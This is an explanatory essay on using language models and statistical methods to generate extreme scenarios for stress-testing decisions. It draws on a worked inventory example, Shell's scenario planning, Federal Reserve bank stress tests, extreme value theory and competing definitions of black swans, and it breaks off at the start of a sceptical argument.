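# Using language models to generate extreme scenarios for stress-testing decisions

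## What a stress test does and what a language model adds to it

A stress test examines how a decision would perform under severe conditions, whether or not those conditions are likely. Bank supervisors use stress tests to see whether lenders could survive a deep recession, and companies and governments use them on investments, supply arrangements and emergency plans. The tester describes a bad course of events, works out how badly the decision would turn out if those events happened, and then keeps the decision or changes it. For decades, planners, economists and committees wrote these descriptions. More recently, people have begun to give the task to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can write a detailed account of a port closure or a currency collapse in seconds, but it takes much longer to find out whether that account makes a good test.

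### A decision, a scenario and a loss

The decision under test, written a, may be a plan, a policy, a portfolio or an automated agent. The scenario, written s, is a description of a course of events, usually a narrative with numbers. The loss function L(a, s) measures how bad the outcome is if decision a is taken and scenario s occurs. Uncertain Futures' *Stress testing*, a web guide to planning methods, uses the terms decision alternatives, conditions and measures of performance for these three parts.

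Take an invented manufacturer that depends on one imported part and must decide how many weeks' supply of it to keep in stock. Each week of stock costs 0.1 million dollars a year. If the part stops arriving for longer than the stock lasts, the factory stands still, and every week of standstill costs 2 million. Write a for the weeks of stock and d for the weeks of disruption in the year. Then, in millions of dollars,

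L = 0.1a + 2 max(0, d − a).

The manufacturer pays the first term every year, whether or not there is a disruption. In the second term, max(0, d − a) is the number of weeks by which the disruption outlasts the stock, or zero if the stock is enough. The managers have narrowed the choice to 2, 6 or 12 weeks of stock.

| Weeks of disruption | Loss with 2 weeks of stock | Loss with 6 weeks | Loss with 12 weeks |
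|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 36.2 | 28.6 | 17.2 |

In a year without disruption, the smallest stock is the cheapest and costs a million dollars less than the largest. Four weeks of disruption are enough to make it the worst of the three. At twenty weeks, all three lead to heavy losses, which may lead the managers to look for a second supplier instead of a bigger warehouse.

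The made-up company faces a real problem. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a study of automated scenario planning, uses shipping routes and a manufacturer's parts stock as one of its two cases. Its record of real events includes the blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021, the diversion of container lines away from the Red Sea starting in December 2023, and the production stops of January 2024.

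### How it differs from a forecast and from a sensitivity check

A forecaster would start by estimating how likely each value of d is, which does matter to the final choice. Going from 6 to 12 weeks of stock costs an extra 0.6 million every year and saves 12 million in any year with a disruption of 12 weeks or more. Counting only the savings in those years, the larger stock breaks even if such a year happens once every twenty years. But a company with ten years of import records can hardly tell a one-in-twenty-year event from a one-in-a-hundred-year event. The stress tester leaves the frequency open and works out how each choice turns out if the long disruption happens.

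In a sensitivity check, unlike a stress test, the analyst changes only one input and recalculates. Suppose the manufacturer holds 6 weeks of stock and faces 10 weeks of disruption, for a loss of 8.6 million. Raising the cost of a week's standstill from 2 to 3 million adds 4 million to the loss. Lengthening the disruption from 10 to 14 weeks, at the old cost, adds 8 million. An analyst who made both checks might expect the two changes together to add 12 million, but they add 16 million, because the four extra weeks also cost 3 million each. Bad events tend to change several inputs at once, and a scenario can include all of these changes. For example, a closed port can lengthen the wait for the part and bring penalty claims from customers in the same month.

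Usage varies. The TCFD's *The Use of Scenario Analysis in Disclosure of Climate-Related Risks and Opportunities* (2017), guidance from an international task force on how companies report climate risk, distinguishes scenarios from forecasts and sensitivity analyses. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, counts sensitivity analysis as a kind of stress testing. The narrower sense of stress testing, which centres on a scenario, is the relevant one for language models because they supply the narrative.

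### Five criteria, and Shell before the oil embargo

Scenario planning is the practice of preparing an organisation for a few contrasting futures without betting on any of them. Its practitioners judge scenarios by five criteria, and Abdelwahed and colleagues and the TCFD give nearly the same list:

- **Plausible:** the events could happen. They need not be likely, and Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.
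- **Internally consistent:** the parts of the story fit together.
- **Relevant:** the scenario bears on the decision at hand, so a scenario that is relevant to a bank may be useless to a shipping line.
- **Challenging:** it goes against what the organisation expects.
- **Differentiated:** the scenarios in the set differ in structure, and are not variations on one base case. A single scenario cannot pass or fail this one.

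The standard illustration is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which in the late 1960s planned with six-year forecasts that assumed more of the same. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an account by the man who ran the company's scenario work, describes a first attempt to improve on these forecasts. Shell developed four scenarios, including one with no surprises, one in which the producer governments' tax take tripled and one with low economic growth. The set covered a wide span and each scenario was consistent, but Shell's top managers could not use it because it put numbers on uncertainties they already knew about and gave them no way to judge between them.

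The planners then studied the oil producers one at a time. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it had a reason to want higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia was on course to earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to keep pumping. In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios based on this work. In one, oil supply was disrupted in 1975 and prices rose steeply. In the other, enough oil remained available, and the planners described the conditions this would require. One version needed three miracles: huge finds in every oil province at once, producers content to run down their reserves for the consumers' benefit, and no war or accident in a world without spare capacity. The planners made this version implausible on purpose, so that managers who were still ordering tankers could see what they had to believe to keep ordering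 them.

Consistency is the easiest criterion to underrate. Abdelwahed and colleagues show why with a simplified version of the Shell case, in which a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but the scenario is contradictory if the embargo stays in force after the split, because a divided cartel cannot enforce one. Checking each event separately would miss this, so the check has to cover the whole sequence.

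The embargo came in the autumn of 1973, about two years before the date in the scenarios. The exercise also changed less inside the company than its reputation suggests. By Wack's own account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentations. For the next round, the planners added versions in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure Shell's "regret" at preparing too early (the extra loss compared with the best decision for the same scenario). *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from the company's scenario archives, treats the story of Shell's foresight as a myth that Wack and a later colleague built up, and finds that Shell also used the scenarios to influence governments and the public. I think most historians would accept that the planners presented managers with a real change in the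 oil market before it happened, though with the wrong date and to limited effect.

### The bank tests and their numbers

Bank stress testing began as a numerical exercise. Large international banks started running their own tests in the early 1990s, mostly for internal use. Public stress testing in the United States began in February 2009, during the financial crisis, when supervisors started testing the 19 largest bank holding companies against two scenarios. The baseline followed the consensus of economic forecasters. The "more adverse" scenario was a deeper and longer recession, with unemployment averaging 10.3 percent in 2010 and house prices falling 22 percent in 2009.

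In the terms above, a is the capital and the loans a bank holds, s is the path of the economy, and L is what the bank loses along that path. According to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), the 19 firms would lose about $600 billion over two years in the more adverse scenario, and ten of them would fall short of the required capital by $185 billion in all. Asset sales, other capital measures and better earnings soon cut that gap to $75 billion. The GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by the US Congress's audit office, reports that nine of the ten raised the money privately and the tenth got it from the Treasury.

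Critics said at the time that the adverse scenario was too mild, and they had good reason. Based on forecasters' past accuracy, the supervisors themselves estimated a roughly 10 percent chance that unemployment in 2010 would be at least as high as the scenario assumed. But the scenario was harsh by historical standards. Its rise in unemployment was more severe than in any US recession since the 1930s. The supervisors derived loan losses of 9.1 percent over two years from it, higher than any that US commercial banks had recorded since 1920, including during the Depression. Such harsh conditions had become plausible because the economy was already in decline when the test began.

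The test is now annual. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) combines a short narrative, in which investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks, with quarterly paths for 28 variables. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 to 10 percent, share prices fall about 58 percent and house prices fall 30 percent. In June the Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the 32 banks tested would lose a combined total of more than $708 billion in this scenario and that all would stay above their minimum capital. Much of the work is making the 28 paths consistent with one another. The Fed uses published guides to set the rise in unemployment, then an economic model to produce matching paths for growth, incomes and inflation.

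### How a language model writes a scenario

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To generate text, software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step, often thousands of times. This process is called sampling, and the text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt. Because each token is picked at random, the same prompt can produce a different scenario on each run.

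Temperature is a setting that controls how far the picking favours the likeliest tokens. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose, with invented figures, that a draft has reached the words "the port stayed closed for" and that at T = 1 the candidates are "two" weeks at 60 percent, "six" at 30 and "twenty" at 10. At T = 0.5 they become about 78, 20 and 2 percent. At T = 2 they become about 47, 33 and 19. So a higher temperature makes the long closure commoner, but it does the same for every other unlikely token, including those that wreck the sentence or contradict the page before. That makes it a poor control for severity.

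In retrieval, software searches a collection of outside documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model starts writing. For the manufacturer, these passages might come from supplier contracts, shipping logs and this week's news about a strike. Without them, the model has only the prompt and what it learned in training. The model, its prompts, the retrieved documents and any output filters together make up a generator, which produces scenarios.

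A language model can write a scenario from a one-line request, such as one for a severe disruption to the supply of an imported part. Its training text includes many news reports, company filings, histories and official scenarios, which describe how a cause leads to a sequence of events, with dates, durations and costs. The model continues the request in the same pattern. It might describe a fire at the only supplier, then a scramble for substitutes, then eleven weeks without parts. The model samples the figure of eleven weeks in the same way as the words around it. Unlike the Fed's growth figures, which come from equations that link them to unemployment, a language model's figures have no such basis unless someone has it run a calculation or gives it data to work from.

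Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the traditional scenario workshop as a small group of experts who produce three to five narratives. The experts consider only the factors they have time for, lean towards futures that feel familiar, and cannot meet again every time conditions change. A generator can write hundreds of scenarios overnight and be run again the next day. Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a planning program, which works through the sequences of events allowed by rules that an analyst has written. A language model doesn't need such rules, so nothing in it rules out an inconsistent scenario, such as one in which an embargo outlasts the cartel behind it. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that model-written narratives read smoothly but often fail to remain consistent, and that hallucinations (false statements in a confident tone) weaken their credibility. They draw this from earlier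 studies of older models, but smooth prose is still no evidence that a scenario is consistent.

### What to ask of a generated scenario

*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) starts from three requirements that the Basel Committee sets for bank stress tests: scenarios should be plausible, be severe, and suggest action that reduces the risk. The method is to define a region of plausible values for the risk factors and search it for the worst loss. This requires a probability distribution for those factors, which generated prose does not provide. When a language model generates hundreds of scenarios, it also matters how much they differ from one another, which is not a concern when searching for a single worst case.

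Suppose the manufacturer's generator returns a storm that shuts the supplier's port for ten weeks. The managers need to judge whether this is severe compared with the disruption they already expect, or even a black swan, an event with large consequences that lay outside their expectations. They also need to judge whether a port could plausibly stay shut that long without the supplier finding another. If the next nineteen scenarios are storms at other ports, they need to decide whether they have twenty scenarios or one. Finally, they need to ask whether the scenario helps them choose how much stock to hold. With these costs, 2 weeks of stock is cheapest for disruptions of up to 2 weeks, 6 weeks for disruptions of 3 to 6 weeks, and 12 weeks for anything longer, so a second scenario with eleven weeks of disruption instead of ten would not change the choice. The managers could also run a reverse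 stress test, which works backwards from a ruinous loss to the events that might cause it, but they would still have to ask whether each scenario gave them a reason to hold a different amount of stock.

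## Why past records leave out extreme events

The manufacturer could start by looking for severe disruptions in its own import records. Nobody could call these implausible, because they really happened. But past records usually have poor coverage, meaning that they contain only a small share of the ways a decision could fail. The record may be too short to include a rare event, the system may have changed since the record began, or events that have each happened before may not yet have happened together. Collecting more years of data helps with rare events, but it does little about new combinations and can make the problem of a changed system worse.

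### A tsunami, a mortgage crisis and two closed straits

Japan's earthquake records were too short to include an event like that of March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake off the Tohoku coast sent a tsunami across the Sendai Plain. Okamura (2012), in *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami*, describes the evidence behind the official view of the risk before then. Seismometers had been running for about a hundred years, and written records were detailed enough to estimate magnitudes only from 1603 onwards. These records included many earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 but none of magnitude 9. Layers of sand under the rice fields suggest that giant tsunamis reached the plain about once every 500 years, so four centuries of good records could easily miss one.

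American mortgage lenders had plenty of data, but it came from a market that no longer worked the same way. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a statistical model of defaults to subprime loans issued from 1997 to 2000, then applied it to loans issued from 2001 onwards. It predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as lenders sold more of their loans to investors. A lender that expects to keep a loan has a reason to find out whether the borrower's job is safe or whether the appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Investors could not verify this information, so lenders had little reason to keep collecting it. A borrower who got a loan in 2006 was therefore a worse risk than one with the same credit score in 1998. When the researchers tested a model on loans from 1999 and 2000, before selling loans to investors had become widespread,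 its errors averaged about zero. Falling house prices also contributed to the later errors, but about half the error remained after Rajan and colleagues allowed for house prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans.

A new combination of disruptions occurred this year. The Strait of Hormuz, which carried roughly a fifth of the world's oil, has been under heavy restrictions since 2 March 2026. Saudi Arabia responded by sending some of its crude through a pipeline to ports on the Red Sea. Then, on 20 July, Yemen's Houthi movement declared a blockade of Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the Red Sea's southern end. According to Haver Analytics' *The Economics of a Chokepoint Crisis* (2026), tanker volume through Hormuz fell by about 99 percent in the first month, and volume on the alternative routes also fell after the Houthi blockade. Ships had avoided the Red Sea before, but never while Hormuz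 was closed. The two closures were not independent, because Iran borders Hormuz and backs the Houthis, so one conflict could close both straits. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore have underestimated the chance of both happening together.

### Twenty years without a long disruption

Suppose the manufacturer finds twenty years of import records, and no disruption in them lasted 12 weeks or more. If the chance of such a disruption in any year is p, the probability that n years contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a once-in-a-century disruption, p is 1 percent, so the probability that twenty years of records contain none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

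The managers also need to know how high p could be, given that the record is empty. The usual convention is to take the value of p at which an empty record would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, uses the same formula for trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For twenty years without an event, the formula gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 14 percent a year. That is almost three times the 5 percent a year at which the larger stock breaks even, so the empty record is not enough to choose between 6 and 12 weeks of stock.

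| Years of records, all without a long disruption | Chance that a 1-percent-a-year disruption is missing | 95 percent upper bound on the annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 82% | 14% |
| 59 | 55% | just under 5% |
| 299 | 5% | just under 1% |

The bound would fall below 5 percent after 59 years without a long disruption, and below 1 percent after 299 years.

The arithmetic assumes that the years are independent and that the chance stays constant, but neither assumption is safe here. A war or a trade dispute can last for several years, so twenty calm years in a row may be one long calm spell and give the managers less information than twenty independent years would. The chance also changes as suppliers merge and routes shift. A manufacturer with 59 years of records would be counting years from the 1960s, when it bought different parts from different suppliers and shipped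 them in different ways. Pooling recent records from similar companies reduces the need for old ones but may add little information, because the same event can affect every company. Twenty companies with three years each make 60 company-years, but a closed strait would disrupt all twenty in the same month, so the pooled record may be little more informative than three years of records from one company.

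### Resampling and extreme value theory

Resampling is the simplest way to get more out of a short record. A program draws past years at random, with repeats, and joins them into thousands of simulated decades. Two bad years that were ten years apart can come one after the other. But no simulated year can be worse than the worst real one. If the longest disruption on record is three weeks, six weeks of stock will be enough in every simulated year, and twelve weeks will look like a waste of money.

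Banks had a similar problem. Many replay past market movements to calculate value-at-risk, a loss they expect to exceed on only a small share of days. According to *To model the real world, quants turn to synthetic data*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, trading losses repeatedly exceeded these estimates during the pandemic. A program can also draw each variable separately, combining a port closure from one year with a strike from another. This produces new combinations, but only as often as they would occur by chance, and it loses any link like the one between the two straits.

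Extreme value theory goes beyond the worst observation. The analyst fits a curve to the largest values, such as the longest delay in each year, and extends it past the data. The curve is usually the generalised extreme value distribution:

P(Y ≤ y) = exp{−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here Y is the largest value in a year, μ sets the position of the curve, σ sets its spread and ξ sets how quickly its tail thins out. For most distributions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards this form, which is the mathematical justification for using it. If ξ is negative, the curve stops at a finite maximum, μ − σ/ξ, and gives anything above it a probability of zero.

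The chance of an extreme delay depends heavily on ξ. In an invented example for the manufacturer, delays are measured in weeks and μ and σ both equal 1. If ξ is −0.2, no delay can exceed six weeks. If ξ is 0.2, the chance of a delay of more than 12 weeks is about 0.3 percent a year, and if ξ is 0.4, it is about 1.5 percent. Twenty yearly maxima are usually too few to tell these three curves apart. Climate researchers can see the same difficulty in simulations, which run for much longer than any weather record. *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations* (Huang, 2015) fits such curves to 1,000-year runs and advises caution about inferring rare extremes from short series.

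The June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest was hotter than many statistical models fitted to earlier records allowed. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) used records from 438 US weather stations for 1950 to 2020. When they fitted each station separately and allowed only for greenhouse gases, the 2021 temperature was above the estimated maximum at more than 38 percent of stations, which means the model gave it zero probability there. Adding drought, ocean conditions and urban growth reduced the share to 28 percent. Using data from neighbouring stations in each station's estimate reduced it to 10.3 percent, and also modelling how extreme heat affects many stations at once reduced it to 3.4 percent.

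A better statistical model can therefore get much more out of the same record. But Zhang and colleagues built theirs after the heatwave, knowing which event the simpler models had missed. They also had data from hundreds of stations, while the manufacturer has one series of delays. They report that, days earlier, a band of moist air over the Pacific had warmed the air that later sank over the region, a cause that sets this heatwave apart from the known cases. Anyone who fits a curve to past summers assumes that the next extreme will come from the same process as the earlier ones.

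Weather researchers can go beyond past records by simulating the weather. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a weather model to find small changes in starting conditions that would have made Hurricane Fiona far more dangerous. Fiona went north over the Atlantic in 2022, but the altered storm turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Nobody has a comparably tested model of suppliers, ports and governments.

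### SwanSynthetiX and the crisis it learned from

Earlier work trained neural networks to produce artificial crisis data. *Unleashing the Unpredictable* (Abdel Khaliq, Janzen and Maass, 2024) introduced SwanSynthetiX, which combined extreme value theory with a generative adversarial network. Such a network is a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to tell it from real data. SwanSynthetiX came before language models were the usual tool for writing scenarios, but it shows what this kind of generator can learn.

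Abdel Khaliq and colleagues used German energy and price series from 2016 onwards. They labelled the period up to June 2021 as normal and the next 18 months as black swan data, by which they meant the far tail of a distribution. They divided those 18 months into six stretches of 92 days, fitted an extreme value curve to each and drew 1,888 extra samples from each curve. They trained the network on the enlarged data, together with context such as weather, gas imports and electricity demand.

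SwanSynthetiX did well on the tests that Abdel Khaliq and colleagues chose. In one, a separate classifier tried to tell real crisis data from artificial data, with a lower score meaning that the artificial data were more realistic. SwanSynthetiX scored 0.08, and TimeGAN, the best of the older methods, scored 0.42. But a generator does well on this test by matching a crisis that the network had already seen, so one that produced an equally plausible energy crisis with a different course would have scored worse. The researchers concede that relying on historical data conflicts with the unpredictability of black swans. It is also hard to decide which data are extreme, and the period they labeled "normal" includes the first year of the pandemic.

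Models trained on past data can still perform well in extreme conditions. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three AI weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. Earlier work had raised the concern that such models do well only in conditions that their training data cover. The two operational models improved on a conventional forecasting system by a larger margin near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. However, a forecasting model starts from the actual state of the atmosphere a few days before the event, while a model that generates a stress scenario also has to come up with the start of the crisis.

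### Stretching ordinary samples into extreme ones

Deo (2026), in *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, offers a more principled way to go beyond the record. Large-deviations theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink as the events become more extreme. Suppose a large loss can happen in two ways, with probabilities proportional to e^(−2t) and e^(−3t), where t grows with the size of the loss. The first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second at t = 1 and about 150 times as likely at t = 5. At high enough losses, almost every case comes from the most likely way or ways. Deo treats a scenario as plausible if it is close to one of these, which is a stricter test than whether it could happen at all.

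The method takes past samples, each a list of values for the risk factors, and pushes them outwards:

1. The analyst chooses a loss threshold u and a stretch factor s greater than 1.
2. A program multiplies each value zⱼ in a sample by s to the power κⱼ, where κⱼ = log(1 + zⱼ) / maxᵢ log(1 + zᵢ). The largest value in the sample gets the full factor s, and smaller values get less.
3. The program calculates the loss for every stretched sample and keeps the samples whose loss exceeds u.
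4. The samples that remain are the stress scenarios. In the experiments, Deo used the smallest s that left about 50 of them.

Suppose the manufacturer has a year with a three-week port closure and a one-week stoppage at the supplier, and s is 4. The port closure has κ = 1 and becomes 12 weeks. The stoppage has κ = log 2 / log 4 = 0.5, so its multiplier is 2 and it becomes two weeks. If one follows the other, the total disruption grows from 4 weeks to 14, and the loss with 6 weeks of stock rises from 0.6 million to 16.6 million. The unequal multipliers matter because some risk factors rarely take large values even in bad times, and multiplying those by 4 would push them to levels they would almost never reach. Deo proves that, under the theory's assumptions, the most likely routes to a large loss are the same in the stretched samples as in the original distribution.

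Deo tested this on two simulated financial networks. One had 30 reinsurers exposed to 10 sources of loss. The other had 20 outside risk factors and 30 banks that owed one another money, and Deo linked the banks in three different patterns. Deo gave the generator between 250 and 1,000 samples and compared its output with a reference set drawn from a million simulated cases. One comparison method resampled the large losses in the data. Another was a Gaussian copula, a standard model that joins several variables through their correlations, and Deo gave it the correct distribution for each variable.

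On the reinsurance network, the Gaussian copula produced 100,000 samples without a single loss above the level that only one case in a thousand exceeds. Resampling had few such losses to draw on, since 1,000 samples contain one on average. The stretched samples stayed close to the reference set on these losses, on the share of institutions in distress and on how concentrated the losses were. On the banking network, at the milder level of one case in a hundred, stretching did better than both the Gaussian copula and resampling under all three patterns of links.

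These results are good, but the test favoured the method because all the data were simulated from a family of distributions that the theory covers. The theory requires tails that thin out fairly quickly, which rules out the power-law tails that analysts often find in financial and disaster losses. It also requires the loss to grow roughly in proportion to the stress once the stress is large, which is true of the manufacturer's formula but not of a real company that goes bankrupt after ten weeks. Because the method concentrates on the most likely routes to a large loss, it will mostly leave out unlikely routes that the managers might be able to block cheaply.

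### Why a new mechanism cannot appear

All these methods need someone to name the variables first. The manufacturer's table might have one column for port closures and another for stoppages at the supplier. Resampling, curve fitting and stretching can make the numbers in those columns larger or combine them in new ways, but they cannot add a column for an export ban. Adding that column by hand does not help much if no ban has ever happened, because every entry would be zero and would stay zero under Deo's multiplication whatever the value of s.

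The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 involved a new mechanism. Kurmayer reports in *Iberian Blackout Was 'First Of Its Kind', EU Expert Panel Concludes* that earlier blackouts had typically come from a sharp drop in voltage. In this one the voltage rose too high. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected one after another. Grid operators were already measuring voltage, so that information was available, unlike the export ban, which is missing from the manufacturer's table. But a scenario model trained on past blackouts would have learned to produce deeper voltage drops. For it to produce the 2025 event, someone would have had to suspect that high voltage could bring down a national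 grid and build that into the model.

### Text as a wider record

Text covers much more than tables of numbers do, including accident investigations, near misses, disasters in other countries and engineers' analyses of failures that have not happened yet. A language model trained on such text might suggest an export ban as a scenario for a manufacturer that has never faced one. This is the main argument for using text to fill the gaps in numerical records, and the cases above support part of it.

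A Japanese court chronicle described the earthquake of 869, a thousand years before seismometers existed, and a tsunami that flooded vast areas inland. But it did not give the size of the tsunami or how far the damage spread. As Okamura explains, geologists had to dig for the sand the wave left behind and simulate which earthquakes could have carried it that far. They estimated a magnitude of at least 8.4 and sent their results to the government's earthquake headquarters in the spring of 2010. The headquarters had nearly finished its evaluation when the 2011 earthquake struck. Written records can also miss an event entirely. Sand deposits on the coast of eastern Hokkaido point to a giant tsunami in the 17th century that no surviving document from the island mentions.

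Text also contains people's judgements about what is worth considering. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* (2026) describes two planning exercises, in 2007 and 2022, in which energy experts considered a full closure of the strait and left it out. A participant in the first recalls that the idea "was laughed out of the room". In 2022, one reason was that it had never happened. Militaries had modelled conflict around the strait extensively, though usually separately from the energy planners, and the International Energy Agency says that its emergency planning had long considered a closure. A language model could in principle connect these fields, as far as the military work is public, but it could also learn from the energy planners' reports that a full closure isn't worth discussing. Old text, like old data, also describes an old system. For example, the 2007 exercise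 took place before cheap drones could badly damage a large tanker.

The bias towards famous and dramatic events is harder to measure, but there is a hint of it in the Japanese case. Awareness was high on the Sanriku coast, where people remembered the destructive tsunamis of 1611, 1896 and 1933, and communities had taken some precautions. Awareness was very low on the Sendai Plain, even though historians knew that the 1611 tsunami had done severe damage there too. Something similar probably happens with supply disruptions. Reporters around the world covered the ship that blocked the Suez Canal for six days in 2021, but a small supplier's bankruptcy that cuts off the supply of a part for four months may get one paragraph in a trade magazine. Companies that narrowly avoid a shutdown also have good reason not to disclose it.

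So how often an event appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens. If 30 of the manufacturer's 100 generated scenarios involve a blocked canal, the managers can learn something about the model from that count, but almost nothing about how often canals are blocked. Text may alert them to a risk such as an export ban, but generated scenarios are not observations, so producing more of them does not change the 14 percent upper bound on the chance of a long disruption.

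## What counts as a black swan, and whether a model can write one

Researchers define "black swan" in several conflicting ways. A generated scenario about an export ban looks like one if nobody at the manufacturer has thought about such a ban, but whether it counts depends on the definition. Under one definition, a sceptic can argue that no language model could ever write a black swan.

### Taleb's definition and the turkey

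Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the term its current meaning. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb lists three attributes. The event lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past "can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people come up with explanations that make it seem predictable. Taleb's examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the stock market crash of 1987 and the spread of the internet, so a black swan can also be welcome. Taleb argues that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one for the victims but not for the attackers.

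*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) illustrates the problem with the example of a turkey. A farmer feeds it for 1,000 days, and each day makes the turkey's statisticians more confident that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the butcher kills it, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher.

The turkey's statisticians could have used the formula for a record with no events. After 1,000 days without a slaughter, the 95 percent upper bound on the daily chance is about 0.3 percent, which means the chance of slaughter within the next year could be as high as two in three. The formula also assumes that the chance is the same every day, but the butcher follows a schedule. Learning that schedule would have helped more than collecting another 1,000 days of data.

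Some black swans happen only because nobody expects them. Taleb argues that if the risk of the September 11 attacks had seemed conceivable the day before, airliners would have had locked, bulletproof cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened. If that is right, people who read a scenario and can act on it may prevent the event it describes. The scenario will then look like a false alarm. Taleb thinks a legislator who had made the doors compulsory would have received more blame than thanks.

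### Grey swans and statistical outliers

A grey swan is an event that people know is possible but think unlikely. The *Glossary* of Taleb's book gives earthquakes and stock market crashes as examples, and describes them as events that people can partly take into account but cannot calculate precisely. A long port closure is a grey swan for the manufacturer, whose managers know that ports sometimes close.

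In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Barth and Schreft (2025) sort high-impact events by what people knew beforehand. If people know an event can happen and can estimate its likelihood, it is a white swan. If they know it can happen but not how likely it is, it is a grey swan. A black swan is an event that people had not conceived of as possible. Barth and Schreft object to calling black swans tail events, because anyone who places an event in the tail of a distribution already has a rough idea of its probability.

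They also want a definition that does not depend on the observer, but they have trouble applying it. They class the 2003 SARS outbreak as a grey swan and the 2009 H1N1 pandemic as a white one, but COVID-19 as black. They can do this because they allow a black swan to be something that people had contemplated but badly misunderstood. Their test for telling the types apart relies on reactions to the event, such as new laws and the amount of news coverage, so nobody could apply it to a scenario that has not happened.

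Some technical papers call any rare and extreme value a black swan. *Chaotic Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies the term to extreme events in classical chaotic systems, and the SwanSynthetiX researchers used it for the far tail of a distribution. *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) proposes a statistical criterion for sorting events into white, grey and black. The criterion classifies the First World War and the September 11 attacks as black, based on casualties, but the 1987 crash as grey, although Taleb considers it a black swan. Such statistical labels don't account for what people expected. A 14-week port closure could be an extreme outlier in the manufacturer's records but familiar to a shipping insurer.

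### A definition in terms of misperception

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, put the observer's errors into a formal definition. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with a certain probability. A state and an action together form a black swan if people misperceive both the reward and the likelihood. In slightly simplified notation, the two conditions are

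R − u(R) < −C

w(F + p) = w(F), although 0 < p < ε.

R is the true reward, which is negative for a loss, and u(R) is the reward as people perceive it. C is a large constant, so people must underestimate the loss by more than C. p is the true probability of the state-action pair, and it is small but not zero. F is the total probability of all the less likely pairs, and w converts true totals into perceived ones. If adding p to F leaves the perceived total unchanged, people are treating the event as impossible.

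Suppose the true chance of a 20-week export ban is 6 percent a year and nothing else can interrupt the supply. The managers hold 2 weeks of stock and regard a ban as impossible. If pressed, they would guess that they could find a new supplier within 4 weeks, for a loss of 4.2 million dollars. Finding one would actually take the full 20 weeks, for a loss of 36.2 million. So R is −36.2, u(R) is −4.2 and the difference is −32. With C set at 10 and ε at 0.1, the ban meets both conditions. The managers think that holding 2 weeks of stock will cost them 0.2 million a year. The true average is 2.36 million a year, compared with 2.28 million for 6 weeks of stock and 2.16 million for 12.

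A generated scenario could correct either error by persuading the managers that a government could ban exports or that a new supplier would take 20 weeks to find. If it corrected only their view of the ban's consequences, the ban would no longer meet the definition, even if they still thought it impossible. The definition seems too strict, since an event that people had ruled out would still surprise them.

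Lee and colleagues use the definition to argue that black swans can arise in a world that is not changing. They also prove that, under certain conditions, more experience does not close the gap. The agent's estimates converge on the world as the agent perceives it, because every new observation is distorted in the same way. If the manufacturer's staff log every customs delay as port congestion, the managers will learn nothing about export controls from another ten years of logs. The paper's real-world example is less convincing. Lee and colleagues argue that only investors' perceptions changed in the 72 hours before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, but when lenders lose confidence in a bank and withdraw their money, the bank's finances get worse too.

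People can also give rare events too much weight. In an insurance example from the same paper, most people pay 15 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is 10. Taleb's *Glossary* says that people underestimate black swans in general but occasionally overestimate a specific one. A vivid scenario about an export ban could lead the managers to spend too much on that risk while still neglecting the rest.

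### The sceptical argument

A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. A black swan lies outside what is expected.
2. A model trained on past text outputs what that text makes expected.
3. So such a model cannot output a black swan.

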